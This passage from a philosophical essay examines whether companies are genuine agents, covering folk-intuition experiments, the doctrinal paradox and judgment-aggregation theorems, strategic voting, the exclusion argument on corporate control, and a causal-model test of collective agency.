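Moen thinks it never does. He follows Dennett's principle of parsimony, that we should attribute no more of a mind to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. If the beliefs and aims of people can explain what a company does, only the people are agents. He therefore regards talk of the company deciding as a fiction, though often a useful one.

Moen takes a list of three uses for the fiction from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who rejects fictionalism. Some people use it as a figure of speech to avoid listing names, as Quinton did. Others use it to give standing to whoever represents the group, as Hobbes did. Theorists use it as a model, as when scholars of international relations treat a state as one player with one set of aims, though they know its cabinet members disagree. In each case, Moen thinks a more detailed account in terms of individuals is available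 and better.

This directly challenges interpretivism. Moen grants that we can often predict groups by attributing beliefs to them, but argues that this isn't enough to make a group an agent when individuals control the outcome. Realists often compare members with neurons, which we ignore when we explain what a person does. Moen answers that members, unlike neurons, act strategically. A member may vote against her own opinion to get a result she prefers, or arrange the agenda so that only her favourite option comes up, and we cannot understand the outcome without knowing that.

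Suppose a committee will fund a project only if it finds that the market is growing and that the company can serve it. All three members believe that the market is growing, but two of them dislike the project and vote that the market is not growing in order to block it. Someone who treats the committee as a single believer will conclude that it is blind to plain evidence, and will miss the members' reasons for voting as they did. Moen adds that strategic voting limits the value of the fiction even as a model.

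Moen's argument is strongest for small bodies with something at stake. It is weaker for a large company, where much of what happens comes from routines rather than manoeuvres. The department-store buyers whose prices Cyert and March predicted to the penny were following rules that other people had written, not pursuing a strategy against their colleagues. Moen could still fully explain each price by the beliefs and aims of the buyers and of those who wrote the rules, but the simple rule predicts the prices without that information. The force of this objection depends on whether a real agent must be indispensable to the explanation or only part of a good one, and Moen and the interpretivists assume different answers. The hardest case for him is a group whose procedure commits it to a judgment that most of its members reject, and he spends much of his paper on it.

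### What people mean

Quinton claimed that people who speak of a group's mind are speaking indirectly about its members. This is a claim about language that experiments can test. The philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) asked people to rate sentences about an imaginary company, Acme Corp., from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). "Acme Corp. intends to release a new product this January" and "Acme Corp. believes that its profit margin will soon increase" both averaged 6.6, while "Acme Corp. is feeling excruciating pain" averaged 2.7. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people readily attribute beliefs and intentions to companies, but not states that involve conscious feeling.

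Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, repeated the test with 51 people and found the same broad pattern. The five sentences about states such as belief and intention scored between 5.6 and 6.5. Four of the five about feelings scored below 3, and the fifth, about a "sudden urge" to pursue internet advertising, scored 4.0.

They doubted the explanation, however. A company cannot smile, cry or lie awake, and that alone may be why people find it odd to call one joyful. Another group of 22 people rated sentences about Acme's behaviour, and gave 6.2 to "is suing GenCorp" and 1.2 to "is eating a burrito with hot sauce".

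Knobe and Prinz had also compared sentences with and without the word "feeling". Acme could regret its recent decision (average rating 6.1) but could hardly be "feeling regret" (2.8). Sytsma and Machery noticed that only the sentences without "feeling" mentioned what the regret was about. When they instead mentioned it only in the sentences with "feeling", the difference disappeared or slightly reversed.

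| Sentence about Acme | Without "feeling" | With "feeling" |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, with its object | 6.1 (Knobe and Prinz) | 3.9 (Sytsma and Machery) |
| Regret, no object | 3.2 (Sytsma and Machery) | 2.8 (Knobe and Prinz) |
| Upset, with its object | 5.3 (Knobe and Prinz) | 3.9 (Sytsma and Machery) |
| Upset, no object | 3.0 (Sytsma and Machery) | 1.9 (Knobe and Prinz) |

Naming the object raises the score in every pair, as Sytsma and Machery suspected. But "feeling" also lowers it in every row, so Knobe and Prinz may have been partly right. The comparison is only suggestive because the scores come from two groups of participants, and Sytsma and Machery's group gave lower scores to eight of the ten sentences that both groups rated. In a better-matched test, 48 students read that Acme's departments had stopped work to reflect on their mistakes. They rated "is depressed" at 4.1 and "is feeling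 depressed" at 4.0. That study had about a three in four chance of detecting a large effect and could easily have missed a small one.

In both studies, people found it perfectly natural to say that a company intends something, and the dispute about feelings does not affect that result. But a sentence can sound natural and still be shorthand. For example, people say "The White House denied the report" when they mean that officials there denied it.

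Knobe found in 2003 that people judge harmful and helpful side effects differently. When a chairman starts a programme knowing that it will harm the environment, and says he doesn't care, most people say that he harmed it intentionally. When he knows the programme will help the environment and is equally indifferent, most say that he didn't help it intentionally. Michael and Szigeti (2018), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, found the same difference when a group made the choice, even when their questions separated the group's intention from its members' intentions. The psychologists Adam Waytz and Liane Young (2012) found that the more of a mind people attributed to a group, the less they attributed to its members. If "the group thinks" were short for "the members think", people who attributed more of a mind to the group should also attribute more to its members.

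These results count against Quinton's claim about what people mean, at least as a general rule. But French and Velasquez disagree about whether a company really has intentions, and opinion polls can't settle that. People can mean something literally and still be wrong, as they were for centuries when they said that the sun went round the earth.

### Does trusting a company make it an agent?

In *From Trust to Corporate Agency* (2026), Jonathan Tallant and Sareh Pouryousefi argue that our behaviour and our theories about companies can justify believing that corporate moral agents exist. According to most philosophical theories of trust, we can trust only moral agents. Someone who relies on an alarm clock is annoyed when it fails, but doesn't feel betrayed. Yet people speak, behave and theorise as if they trust companies, and Tallant and Pouryousefi argue that this means taking a realist view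 of companies as moral agents. They propose that such agents emerge from a company's people, rules and internal complexity.

In earlier work, they try to show that the trust is directed at the institution itself. According to Toronto Metropolitan University's summary, people get angry with institutional groups and hold them morally responsible, which implies that they trust the groups as distinct from the individuals in them. This is plausible as psychology, since someone who has banked in one place for thirty years may feel betrayed by a hidden charge without having any particular banker in mind.

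The difficulty is in inferring that a company is an agent from people's trust in it. If trust requires a real agent, the customer's feelings alone show only that she treats the bank as something she can trust, which she might do by mistake. If trust requires only that she regard the bank as an agent, she does trust it, but that doesn't show that the bank is one. Either way, the evidence is only that people treat the bank as an agent, and Moen and Velasquez have already given their reasons for refusing to conclude from this that it is one.

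Tallant and Pouryousefi have a reasonable case for taking the step. We believe in many things because our best explanations mention them, and if economists and psychologists couldn't explain customers' behaviour without trust in companies, that would be some reason to take the trust seriously. But those explanations seem to work just as well if customers are mistaken. A fraudulent investment fund can attract deep trust for years, and that trust explains why people hand over their savings. It would explain this equally well if the fund didn't exist.

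## Can a company hold a judgment that none of its members holds?

A company's rules can commit it to a judgment that most of its members reject. When that happens, "the company judged" can hardly be shorthand for what those members think. Lawyers were the first to notice the problem, in courts where several judges sit together.

### A court that contradicts itself

The American law professors Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager wrote about such courts from 1986 onwards. Their standard example is a breach of contract claim before three judges. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

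| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose three judges hear a case in which the defendant is liable only if there was a contract and the defendant breached it. Judges 1 and 3 find a contract, judges 2 and 3 find a breach, and only judge 3 finds both. Every judge applies the law correctly. If they vote on the verdict, the defendant wins, but if they vote on each issue and apply the law to the results, the defendant loses. The outcomes differ because different judges make up the majorities on the two issues. Kornhauser named this the doctrinal paradox, after the legal doctrine that links the issues to the verdict.

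The political philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit think that courts are one case of a general problem. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), they point out that a promotions committee has to judge a candidate's qualifications and experience before it judges whether to promote her. The connected votes may be months apart. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then find in September that it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Pettit called this problem the discursive dilemma. A group can let its members' votes settle each question and risk contradicting itself, or it can stay consistent and sometimes overrule the majority.

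### The pay cut

In the best-known example, three workers own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise so that the company can buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if and only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss.

| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Pay cut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
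| Worker B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A thinks the guard would not work, B thinks the danger is slight, and C cannot afford the loss, so all three oppose the pay cut. But each question passes by two votes to one, and the workers' own rule is to take the cut if all three questions pass. If they follow the rule, the company will hold that the pay cut is right, though nobody in it thinks so. In the court, by contrast, judge 3 agreed that the defendant was liable.

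If the workers voted down the pay cut, they would have trouble explaining to a safety inspector why the company had not bought the guard. The company could not reply that the danger is slight, that guards don't work or that the cost is too high, because a majority of its owners rejects each of those reasons.

### The impossibility theorems

List and Pettit proved that no cleverer way of counting votes would solve the problem. They consider a group of two or more people who judge at least two basic propositions, P and Q, the combined proposition "P and Q", and the negations of all of these. Each member's judgments are complete (she accepts either each proposition or its negation), consistent, and closed under logic (she accepts whatever on the list follows from what she accepts). A procedure turns the members' judgments into one set of judgments for the group. List and Pettit want it to meet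 four conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the procedure gives a result for every possible combination of members' judgments.
- *Collective rationality*: the group's judgments are also complete, consistent and closed under logic.
- *Anonymity*: every member counts equally, so the result stays the same if members swap opinions.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on what members think of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

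The theorem is that no procedure meets all four.

Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of supporters matters, so the group must treat two propositions with equal support alike. If half the members of an even-numbered group accept P and half reject it, the group must accept both P and its negation, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete. In the case of the three judges, let P stand for the contract and Q for the breach. P, Q and the negation of "P and Q" have two supporters each. If the court accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it has to accept "P and Q" while rejecting P. Larger odd-numbered groups face the same problem, since we can add members in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who accepts neither, and the three propositions will still have equal support.

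Systematicity is the easiest condition to question. A group might sensibly demand more support for "this man is guilty" than for "this man is innocent". Franz Dietrich and List therefore proved a variant that allows different standards for different propositions and drops anonymity. The group's judgment on each proposition must still depend only on members' judgments of that proposition, and the group must also accept whatever all its members accept. If the propositions have enough logical connections, only dictatorships meet these conditions, meaning that the group always copies one particular member. List's bibliography *Judgment aggregation* (2008) notes that Dietrich and List could derive the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting on ranked options from their result.

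The condition "enough logical connections" matters here. Suppose the three workers fix their rule about the pay cut in advance and answer no to every question unless all three say yes. They will never contradict themselves, and none of them is a dictator. But the company will hold that the danger is not serious, that the guard would not work and that the loss is unbearable, even though two of its three owners disagree with each of these judgments.

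### How often it happens

A theorem about what can happen doesn't establish how often it happens. In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, List (2002) calculated the probability of collective inconsistency in groups that judge two premises and a conclusion that requires both. He assumed that members are consistent, that they form their views independently, and that any given combination of views is as likely for one member as for another. The table gives his results for a few sets of probabilities, rounded to whole percentages.

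| Chance that a member accepts both premises / only the first / only the second / neither | 3 members | 11 members | 101 members | 1,501 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| 26 / 25 / 25 / 24 | 10% | 24% | 34% | 61% |
| 24 / 27 / 25 / 24 | 10% | 21% | 24% | 17% |
| 55 / 20 / 20 / 5 | 13% | 30% | 16% | under 1% |
| 33 / 33 / 33 / 1 | 22% | 62% | over 99% | over 99% |

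The first figure is easy to check by counting. Three people can produce the paradox only if one accepts both premises, one accepts only the first and one accepts only the second, which happens in 6 of the 64 equally likely combinations. The pay-cut example, in which all three workers oppose the conclusion although each premise wins a majority, is much rarer. With three premises and all views equally likely, it occurs in only 6 of 512 combinations, or about 1.2%, while some inconsistency occurs in 42, or about 8%.

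In large groups, a tiny shift in opinion can push the odds towards certainty or zero, so the figures for big electorates are hard to apply. For a board of three to eleven people, most of these assumptions give odds of roughly one in ten to one in three. But directors talk to each other, read the same papers and often hold connected opinions. List warns that if people who are right about one premise tend to be right about the other, the odds fall drastically, and to zero in the extreme case.

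Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, let members' underlying opinions be related in any way and assume only that the random variation around those opinions is independent. They found that, even in the worst case, the probability of the paradox is zero, shrinks as the group grows, or stays at some constant level, depending on the range of opinions and the voting rule. They also explain that real data are scarce because bodies such as courts vote rarely, on sensitive matters, and often in private. List's nearest real example is a 1990 referendum in California, where fewer than 6% of sampled voters backed the combination of three environmental measures that won. The result was not a contradiction, because nobody asked the voters to approve the combination as a whole.

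### Ways out

A group can avoid contradicting itself by giving up one of List and Pettit's conditions. The main options lead to different results in the case of the three workers.

| Procedure | Pay cut? | The company's reasons | Condition given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises | Yes | Serious danger, effective guard, bearable loss | Systematicity |
| Vote on the conclusion | No | Unsettled, though it must reject at least one premise | Systematicity |
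| Earlier votes bind later ones, with the pay cut first and the loss last | No | Serious danger, effective guard, unbearable loss | Systematicity |
| Worker A decides | No | Serious danger, useless guard, bearable loss | Anonymity |
| Unanimity, otherwise no judgment | No | None | Collective rationality |

Pettit favours voting on the premises in many settings because the group can then give reasons for what it does. Voting on the premises can also be more accurate. Suppose both premises are true and each member has a 60% chance of being right about each, independently. Only about 36% of members will accept both, so a large group that votes on the conclusion will almost certainly get it wrong, while a group that votes on the premises will almost certainly get both right. But List found that if a premise is false, voting on the conclusion gives the right answer at least as often as voting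 on the premises, though sometimes for the wrong reasons.

The rule that earlier judgments bind later ones is closest to how companies work, since boards usually have to fit new decisions around old policies. But under this rule, the order of the votes matters. If the workers vote first on the danger, the guard and the loss, the rule commits them to the pay cut, so whoever writes the agenda may decide the result.

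Letting one person decide is simple, but List and Pettit object that it is undemocratic and wastes what the other members know. Requiring a large majority can also keep the group's judgments consistent. If more than three quarters of the members accept each of four propositions, fewer than a quarter reject each one, so at least one member accepts all four. Since that member's judgments are consistent, the four propositions must be too. But the group will often reach no judgment.

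Majority voting can also give consistent results because of the opinions a group's members happen to hold. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, showed that it stays consistent if the members can line up from left to right so that, on every question, those who say yes all stand on one side of those who say no. The three workers can't line up this way. Each pair of them says yes to a question to which the third says no, so whichever worker stands in the middle, the two at the ends agree on something that she rejects.

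### From the theorem to a group agent

List and Pettit use these results to argue that some groups are agents in their own right.

1. A group that pursues goals needs consistent judgments on connected questions, because nobody can act on a contradiction.
2. If members' votes on each question always settle the group's judgment on it, nothing guarantees consistency.
3. So a group that reliably stays consistent must be prepared to adopt judgments that most or even all of its members reject.
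4. We therefore cannot read off the group's judgment on a question from its members' judgments on the same question, and to explain what the group does we need to attribute judgments to the group itself.
5. Something that forms its own judgments, keeps them consistent and acts on them is an agent.

Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, asks why a group should need to be consistent. He imagines a television station that asks three viewers whether to show Olympic diving in place of one of two drama series. Two want the diving, but two want to keep the first series and two want to keep the second. Nobody would call the viewers irrational, because a different pair makes up each majority. Calling the court or the workers irrational seems to assume that they already form a single agent, which is what the argument is supposed to prove.

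Pettit can answer that the workers share a purpose and the viewers do not. On his account, each worker intends that they run the company together, and intends to do her part partly because she believes the others intend the same. All of this is out in the open among them. So each has her own reason to want consistent decisions, since the company cannot both buy the guard and not buy it. Townsend accepts that this explains why the workers feel the pressure, but he doubts Pettit can explain how they respond to it. If the group has to adopt a procedure to become an agent, it seems that it must already be able to act.

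A company cannot set up its own decision procedure before it exists, so its founders do this by each signing the articles. But if individual people can set up the procedure, individual people may be all we need to explain its results.

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig holds that we can explain institutions entirely through what their members intend and do. In the pay-cut case, anyone who knows that A, B and C each accepted the rule, and how each of them voted, can work out that their pay will fall. None of them thinks the cut is wise, but each knows that they have agreed to take it. Similarly, two friends who agree to eat wherever a guidebook recommends may end up at a restaurant neither would have picked, but we wouldn't conclude that the pair has tastes of its own.

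List and Pettit agree with much of this. They hold that a group is just people organised in a certain way, and that the members' judgments and the procedure for combining them together determine the group's judgments. But they argue that the members' opinions alone don't explain what a company does, because two companies whose workers hold identical opinions can act differently if one votes on premises and the other on conclusions. The friends' choice of restaurant also commits them to nothing afterwards, whereas a company that has judged the danger serious has to take that judgment into account when it buys its next machine.

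This shows that the procedure matters, and Ludwig can accept that. To show that the company is an agent, List and Pettit also need the interpretivist view of agency that Dennett and Tollefsen defend. Someone who rejects that view can accept the whole pay cut example and still describe it as three people following a rule.

### How worker A blocks the pay cut

Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, turns his point about strategic voting against List and Pettit's examples, which assume that members vote honestly.

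Suppose that the workers vote on the premises. A believes that the danger is serious but that the guard is useless, and she doesn't want to pay for it. If she answers honestly, the pay cut goes through. But she can block it alone by saying that the danger is not serious. Only C then says that it is, so the premise fails by two votes to one and the company rejects the pay cut.

| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Pay cut? |
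|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | No (believes yes) | No | Yes | |
| Worker B | No | Yes | Yes | |
| Worker C | Yes | Yes | No | |
| Company | No | Yes | Yes | No |

B could do the same by denying that the guard works, and C by denying that the danger is serious. They don't need to know how the others will vote. The pay cut needs a majority on all three questions, so a worker who only wants to stop it can safely vote no on each. If all three do this, the company will record a unanimous judgment that the danger is not serious, although A and C think it is.

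Moen finds the same pattern under other procedures. When members care mainly about the conclusion, the company reaches the conclusion most of them want, whether they vote on the premises or on the conclusion. When they care mainly about the reasons, the majority's reasons prevail. In both cases the outcome depends on what the members care about, and not on the procedure that was supposed to let the group form judgments of its own.

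Better rules would not remove the temptation to misreport one's views. Dietrich and List proved that, unless one member is a dictator, someone will sometimes be able to change the result by misreporting under any procedure that handles every combination of views on connected questions, always gives complete and consistent results, and responds to the votes at all.

List and Pettit recognize this problem and suggest two remedies. First, a group can choose the procedure that suits what its members care about, such as a vote on the conclusion if they care only about the pay cut, so that nobody gains by lying. Moen replies that the members would still control the result. Second, the group can build a culture in which people approve of honest voting and disapprove of tactical voting. Moen argues that this works only if members know one another's real opinions, want one another's approval, and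 get it for voting honestly. The pay cut example shows that these conditions are hard to meet, because all three workers oppose the cut, so B and C are more likely to thank A for her lie than to reproach her.

Moen's objection seriously weakens the pay-cut example, in which every member has a stake and a motive to lie. It does less damage to List and Pettit's general claim, which requires only that the members of some groups answer honestly. A safety engineer, for example, may have no stake in whether the company buys the guard, or may care more about her professional reputation than about the result. Neither side's theorems show how common such groups are, because that depends on how people behave.

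### Firms with one decider

Most companies don't put connected questions to a vote of their members. If a managing director decides alone about the danger, the guard and the cost, the company's judgments will be consistent as long as hers are, and the paradox never arises. Pettit accepts this. Townsend explains that, for Pettit, a group that speaks through one authorised person or body, as Hobbes imagined, is an agent only in a redundant sense, because we can describe it fully by talking about individuals. The argument from the theorem therefore does not apply to Aron Salomon's boot business, or to any firm that one person runs in practice.

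When boards of directors vote, they usually vote on a single proposal from management. This is a vote on the conclusion, so the directors can pass it unanimously without agreeing on any reason for it.

List and Pettit have a better reply for large companies, where different people often settle different premises. Suppose a company's purchasing rules require it to buy a guard when the safety officer certifies that the danger is serious, an engineer certifies that the guard works, and an accountant certifies that the company can afford it. Each honestly certifies the one point assigned to them. Privately, the safety officer thinks the guard is useless, while the engineer and the accountant think the danger is slight. All three would advise against buying the guard, but their certificates commit the company to buying it.

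If the certificates go to a manager who reads them, trusts them and signs the order, one person in the company does judge that it should buy the guard, and she could have refused. If the purchasing system places the order automatically once the third certificate arrives, the company acts on a conclusion that nobody in it has drawn.

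## If people perform every corporate act, what does the company control?

A company may hold a judgment that nobody in it holds, but it still needs people to act on that judgment. Philip Pettit, who believes that companies are agents, set out the difficulty in 2007 as an argument against his own view:

1. Individual people do whatever a group does.
2. People control what they do, including what they do on behalf of a group.
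3. The same act cannot be under the control of both the group and the individual.
4. So a group controls nothing that it does.

Philosophers call this the exclusion argument, because it concludes that the individual's control excludes the group's. It matters for blame because most philosophers think that agents are responsible only for what they control. In *Collective Responsibility and Group-Control*, András Szigeti says that an agent controls something when it is up to that agent whether it happens. If it is up to Carla whether she signs a contract for the ferry line, it seems not to be up to the ferry line.

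Pettit traces the thought to the thirteenth century. In the 1240s Pope Innocent IV forbade the excommunication of corporate bodies such as colleges and towns, partly because the penalty would fall on innocent members. He also described such a body as a fictional person. Thomas Aquinas defended the ban by arguing that excommunication punishes sin, that sin consists in an act, and that acts generally belong to individuals. He made an exception for acts such as hauling a boat that no one man could move. But he thought a whole community would hardly ever agree to do wrong, so punishing all of it would punish the dissenters too. Aquinas stopped short of Pettit's conclusion because he accepted that some acts belong to many people together but did not suggest that they belong to anything besides those people.

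### The boiling flask

Pettit accepts that individuals do everything a group does and that they control what they do, but he denies that this leaves the group without control. His reply uses an example that he and the philosopher Frank Jackson had devised to explain how a person's thoughts can matter when neurons physically cause everything the person does.

Suppose someone boils water in a closed flask until the glass cracks. One molecule, or a small cluster of them, hits the wall hard enough to break it. The water's temperature made it nearly certain that some molecule would do this. If this one had missed, another would have broken the glass. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the crack, while the molecule produces it.

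Suppose the ferry line has a standing order to pump oily waste into the sea at night. The job is Dan's, but if he doesn't do it Ella must, and if she doesn't Frank must. One night Dan opens the valve. On Pettit's account, Dan controls the act because he carries it out and could have refused, so he is responsible for opening the valve. The company also controls the act, because it arranged for someone to open the valve and for others to step in if Dan didn't, so it is responsible for making sure that someone would.

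The arrangement makes the dumping more likely than any one person's obedience. If each of the three is 90% likely to obey, and their choices are independent, the chance that all three refuse is one in a thousand, so the waste goes overboard 99.9% of the time. The result can also stay the same when people leave. At General Motors, the group that kept the ignition switch out of the recall procedure had several leaders in turn, and the delay outlasted each of them.

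### How staff differ from molecules

The arithmetic assumes that the three employees decide independently. Molecules have no reasons, so one molecule's miss doesn't make another's more likely, but employees often share reasons. If Dan refuses because the dumping is illegal, Ella and Frank may well refuse too, and if exactly the same things would stop all three, the chance of dumping falls back to 90%. A company's control in Pettit's sense is therefore strongest over routine tasks that nobody minds doing, and weaker over acts that trouble people's consciences.

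In another way, the comparison understates what companies can do. Hot water has no means of replacing a molecule that misses, but in a well-run company a supervisor checks for missed tasks and gets them done. On the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, no supervisor checked whether the sleeping assistant bosun had shut the doors, so on the flask account P&O had little control over whether they were shut. The company could still have controlled this by ordering a check, and its critics blamed it for not doing so. To cover such cases, Pettit needs to count what a company could have arranged as well as what it did arrange.

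Szigeti's more basic objection is that responsibility depends on what actually happened, not on whether someone else would have opened the valve. He compares the arrangement to a statistical profile. If people who fit a certain profile are very likely to steal, we can predict that if one of them doesn't, the next probably will, but nobody would hold the profile responsible for the theft. The arrangement also doesn't make Ella step in when Dan refuses, because she chooses to do so, just as he chose not to.

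A realist will answer that the company wrote its standing order, whereas nobody wrote the profile. Szigeti replies that members wrote the order, so the same question arises about the members. The realist also can't say that the order counts as the company's because the company is an agent, since the company must already have control to be an agent.

The comparison with profiles still seems hasty. The thefts go on if a statistician deletes the profile, but the dumping probably stops if the ferry line cancels its standing order. The order makes a difference because Dan read it last week and is acting on it tonight, which looks like ordinary cause and effect. Temperature, by contrast, is just the motion of the molecules taken together and does not come before that motion. So the flask may be the wrong model, and a realist could say more simply that the company causes what its staff do.

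### Can both be causes?

Szigeti also considers a popular view of causation, on which one thing causes another if the effect would happen with it and would not happen without it. In his example, a national bank raises interest rates and inflation then falls. Inflation would not have fallen without the rise, but it would have fallen whichever officials had brought the rise about. On this view, the bank's decision caused inflation to fall, and the particular officials' conduct did not.

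This lets a realist say that the company has control, but only by denying that its members do. If the bank is the cause and its officials are not, then the officials did not control the outcome, and on the usual view they are not responsible for it. Pettit wanted the company's responsibility to add to its members' responsibility without reducing it. If instead the company and its members pass the same tests, so that the effect depends on both in the same way, Szigeti argues that the company contributes nothing beyond what its members contribute and that there is no reason to hold it responsible separately.

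The test is the weak point in this dilemma. It implies that Dan did not cause the spill, because Ella was ready to open the valve and the waste would have gone overboard without him. Nobody would accept that as Dan's defence. Szigeti himself notes that some philosophers of causation, including James Woodward, think the details can be causes even when other details would have had the same effect.

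The standing order and Dan's choice also explain different facts about the spill, much as Pettit said. Without Dan, there would still have been a spill, but he would not have made it. Without the order, there would probably have been no spill. But this difference does not show that the order's influence belongs to a company rather than to the managers who issued it.

### Whose body moves?

Velasquez argued in 1983 that an act belongs to the agent who originates it. An agent originates an act by forming the intention or plan, perhaps with others' help, and carrying it out by moving a body that he or she directly controls. A company has no mind to form a plan and no body of its own, so he concluded that corporate acts always belong to the people who plan and perform them. He later restated the point as the thesis that individual members are causally responsible for every corporate act.

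On this account, a managing director who orders the dumping is still responsible, because she forms the plan and gives the order by speaking or writing it herself. The requirement of bodily movement may be too strict, since a paralysed woman who moves a cursor through a brain implant surely writes her own messages. But even if Velasquez required only direct control, the company would not meet the requirement, because the ferry line's order affects the valve only if Dan decides to obey it, whereas the woman's implant makes no decisions.

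Velasquez's account has more trouble when the people who carry out an act did not plan it. For example, a purchasing system might order a safety guard even though the three specialists who certified the guard all think the company shouldn't buy it. The specialists move their hands but have no plan to buy the guard. Whoever set up the system planned a rule rather than this purchase, and may have left years ago. Velasquez could still trace the purchase to that person, or say that nobody bought the guard intentionally. Both answers are consistent, but both give up the seemingly obvious claim that somebody or something decided to buy it.

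Aquinas's example of the boat also fits Velasquez's charge that realists reason badly about parts and wholes. None of the men can move the boat alone, but it doesn't follow that something other than the men moves it. Likewise, the fact that no one member controls a company doesn't by itself show that the company is an agent.

Pettit's reply starts from what would have happened with different members. If the haulers change every hour and the boat keeps moving, the rota explains why it would have moved with different men on the rope, which a list of the men does not. Velasquez can answer that the rota doesn't pull the boat, and Pettit agrees. They disagree about whether something that only arranges the pulling can control it.

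### Could the company have chosen otherwise?

The business ethicist David Rönnegard thinks there is a simpler objection than Velasquez's. He argues that even if a company could form intentions and act on them, it would lack autonomy because it cannot choose its intentions. The ferry line intends to open a route because its directors voted for one, and it has no separate point of view from which to consider their vote and reject it.

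The philosopher Kendy Hess addresses a similar worry, that companies are puppets controlled by others. According to List (2025), *Can AI systems have free will?*, she answers that companies act from their own "actional springs" and their own "reasons-responsive mechanisms". A mechanism responds to reasons if it would have produced a different act given good enough reason. The ferry line has a ten-year payback policy, so its mechanism responds to reasons if a forecast of a twelve-year payback would have led the board to reject the route.

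The board of Anna, Ben and Carla shows that a company can fail this condition. Ben, who was returning a favour, and Carla, who had taken a bribe, would presumably have voted yes and outvoted Anna even with a twelve-year forecast. On French's account the ferry line opened the route for its own reasons, but by Hess's standard it apparently did not, since that forecast would not have changed the result. Hess could treat the bribe as a fault in the company's mechanism, like a drug in a person's blood.

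Rönnegard can still ask what makes the mechanism the company's own. The fact that no one person controls all of it doesn't answer that question, because several people might each control a part.

List's answer relies on a general account of free will. He thinks anything has free will if it is an agent with beliefs and goals, has alternatives to choose from, and controls what it does through those beliefs and goals. His test for control is much the same as Szigeti's. A belief or goal controls an act if the act would not have happened without it and would have happened with it in similar circumstances. For example, a man's intention to vote yes controls the raising of his arm, even though particular neurons fire to raise it, because a slightly different pattern of firing would have raised it too.

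List thinks that free will requires alternatives only at the level of what a person believes and wants. The exact state of her brain may allow only one next step, while a description of her beliefs and wants leaves several open. The same reasoning would apply to the ferry line. Once we know what each director privately intends, the result of the vote may be certain, but the company's policies and forecasts may leave open whether it will choose Calais or Ostend. This is a reply to Rönnegard, since no person chooses from a standpoint outside her own brain either.

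List argues that companies probably meet all three conditions, and that AI systems could meet them on similar grounds. An agent may exist at a higher level than the staff who make up a company or the algorithms an AI system runs on.

He also argues that we should credit something with free will only when treating it as a chooser gives a clearly better explanation of its behaviour. A thermostat fails this test because we can explain why it turns on the heating at least as well without mentioning choice. Moen would say that companies fail it too, since he thinks that an account of the members' choices is always available and better. A company such as Salomon's certainly fails, because Salomon's own choices explain its behaviour. For a large airline, the answer depends on whether a fuller account of what thousands of staff do explains more than a short account of the airline's aims.

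### A mathematical test

Computer scientists and statisticians have tried to specify exactly when describing a group as a single agent is good enough. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) compares two causal models of the same events. The detailed model contains the individuals, and the simple one replaces them with a single agent.

In these models, something is an agent if it responds rationally to a goal in every situation the model allows. The usual standard of rationality is the "best response", the choice that does most for the goal given what everyone else is doing. A group counts as one agent if the simple model contains such an agent in the group's place and also predicts correctly. To check the predictions, we need a rule for translating changes to the individuals into changes to the single agent, and another for translating outcomes.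 Write *y* for a change to the individuals, *ω*(*y*) for its translation, and *τ* for the translation of outcomes. The requirement is then:

*τ*(what the individuals do after *y*) = what the single agent does after *ω*(*y*)

If chance is involved, the two sides must have the same probabilities. The equation has to hold for every change the translation covers, so it isn't enough for the group to look like an agent once.

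The paper's smallest example has two players who receive the same payoff. They could be the ferry line's ships department and port department, which must each choose a timetable and both want the company to make as much profit as possible.

| Company's profit | Port keeps old timetable | Port adopts new timetable |
|---|---|---|
| **Ships keep old timetable** | 1 | 0 |
| **Ships adopt new timetable** | 0 | 2 |

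If both departments use the old timetable, neither can do better by switching alone, because profit would fall to zero. They may therefore keep using it, though both would prefer to switch together. A single agent choosing for both would always adopt the new timetable, so the simple model predicts only one of the two possible results. The departments therefore do not form one agent, even though they have the same goal.

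If each department instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both adopt the new timetable, as the simple model predicts. The departments' goals and options have not changed, so whether they make up one agent depends on how they reason about each other.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under some technical conditions, a group cannot be an agent except in a trivial sense if its members never revise how they behave, whatever happens to the payoffs or to other people's behaviour. The buyers in Cyert and March's department store set prices by fixed rules, and if nobody would ever change those rules, the store would not count as an agent, however sensible its prices were. This partly supports the individualist, because a company can adjust to new circumstances only if somebody in it does.

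The test can also measure how closely a group resembles one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each voted on how much to pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and measured how well a model with one agent per country predicted the new pollution levels, compared with a baseline that assumed no change.

| How each country decides | Error of one-agent model | Error of baseline |
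|---|---|---|
| Citizens report preferences, with payments that reward honesty, and the country picks the level with the greatest total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Compared with the baseline, the one-agent model cut the error by 95% with honest reporting and by 89% with median voting, but increased it by 9% with a random dictator. The countries were an easier case than the three workers because each country voted on a single number, not on the connected questions that produced contradictions for the workers.

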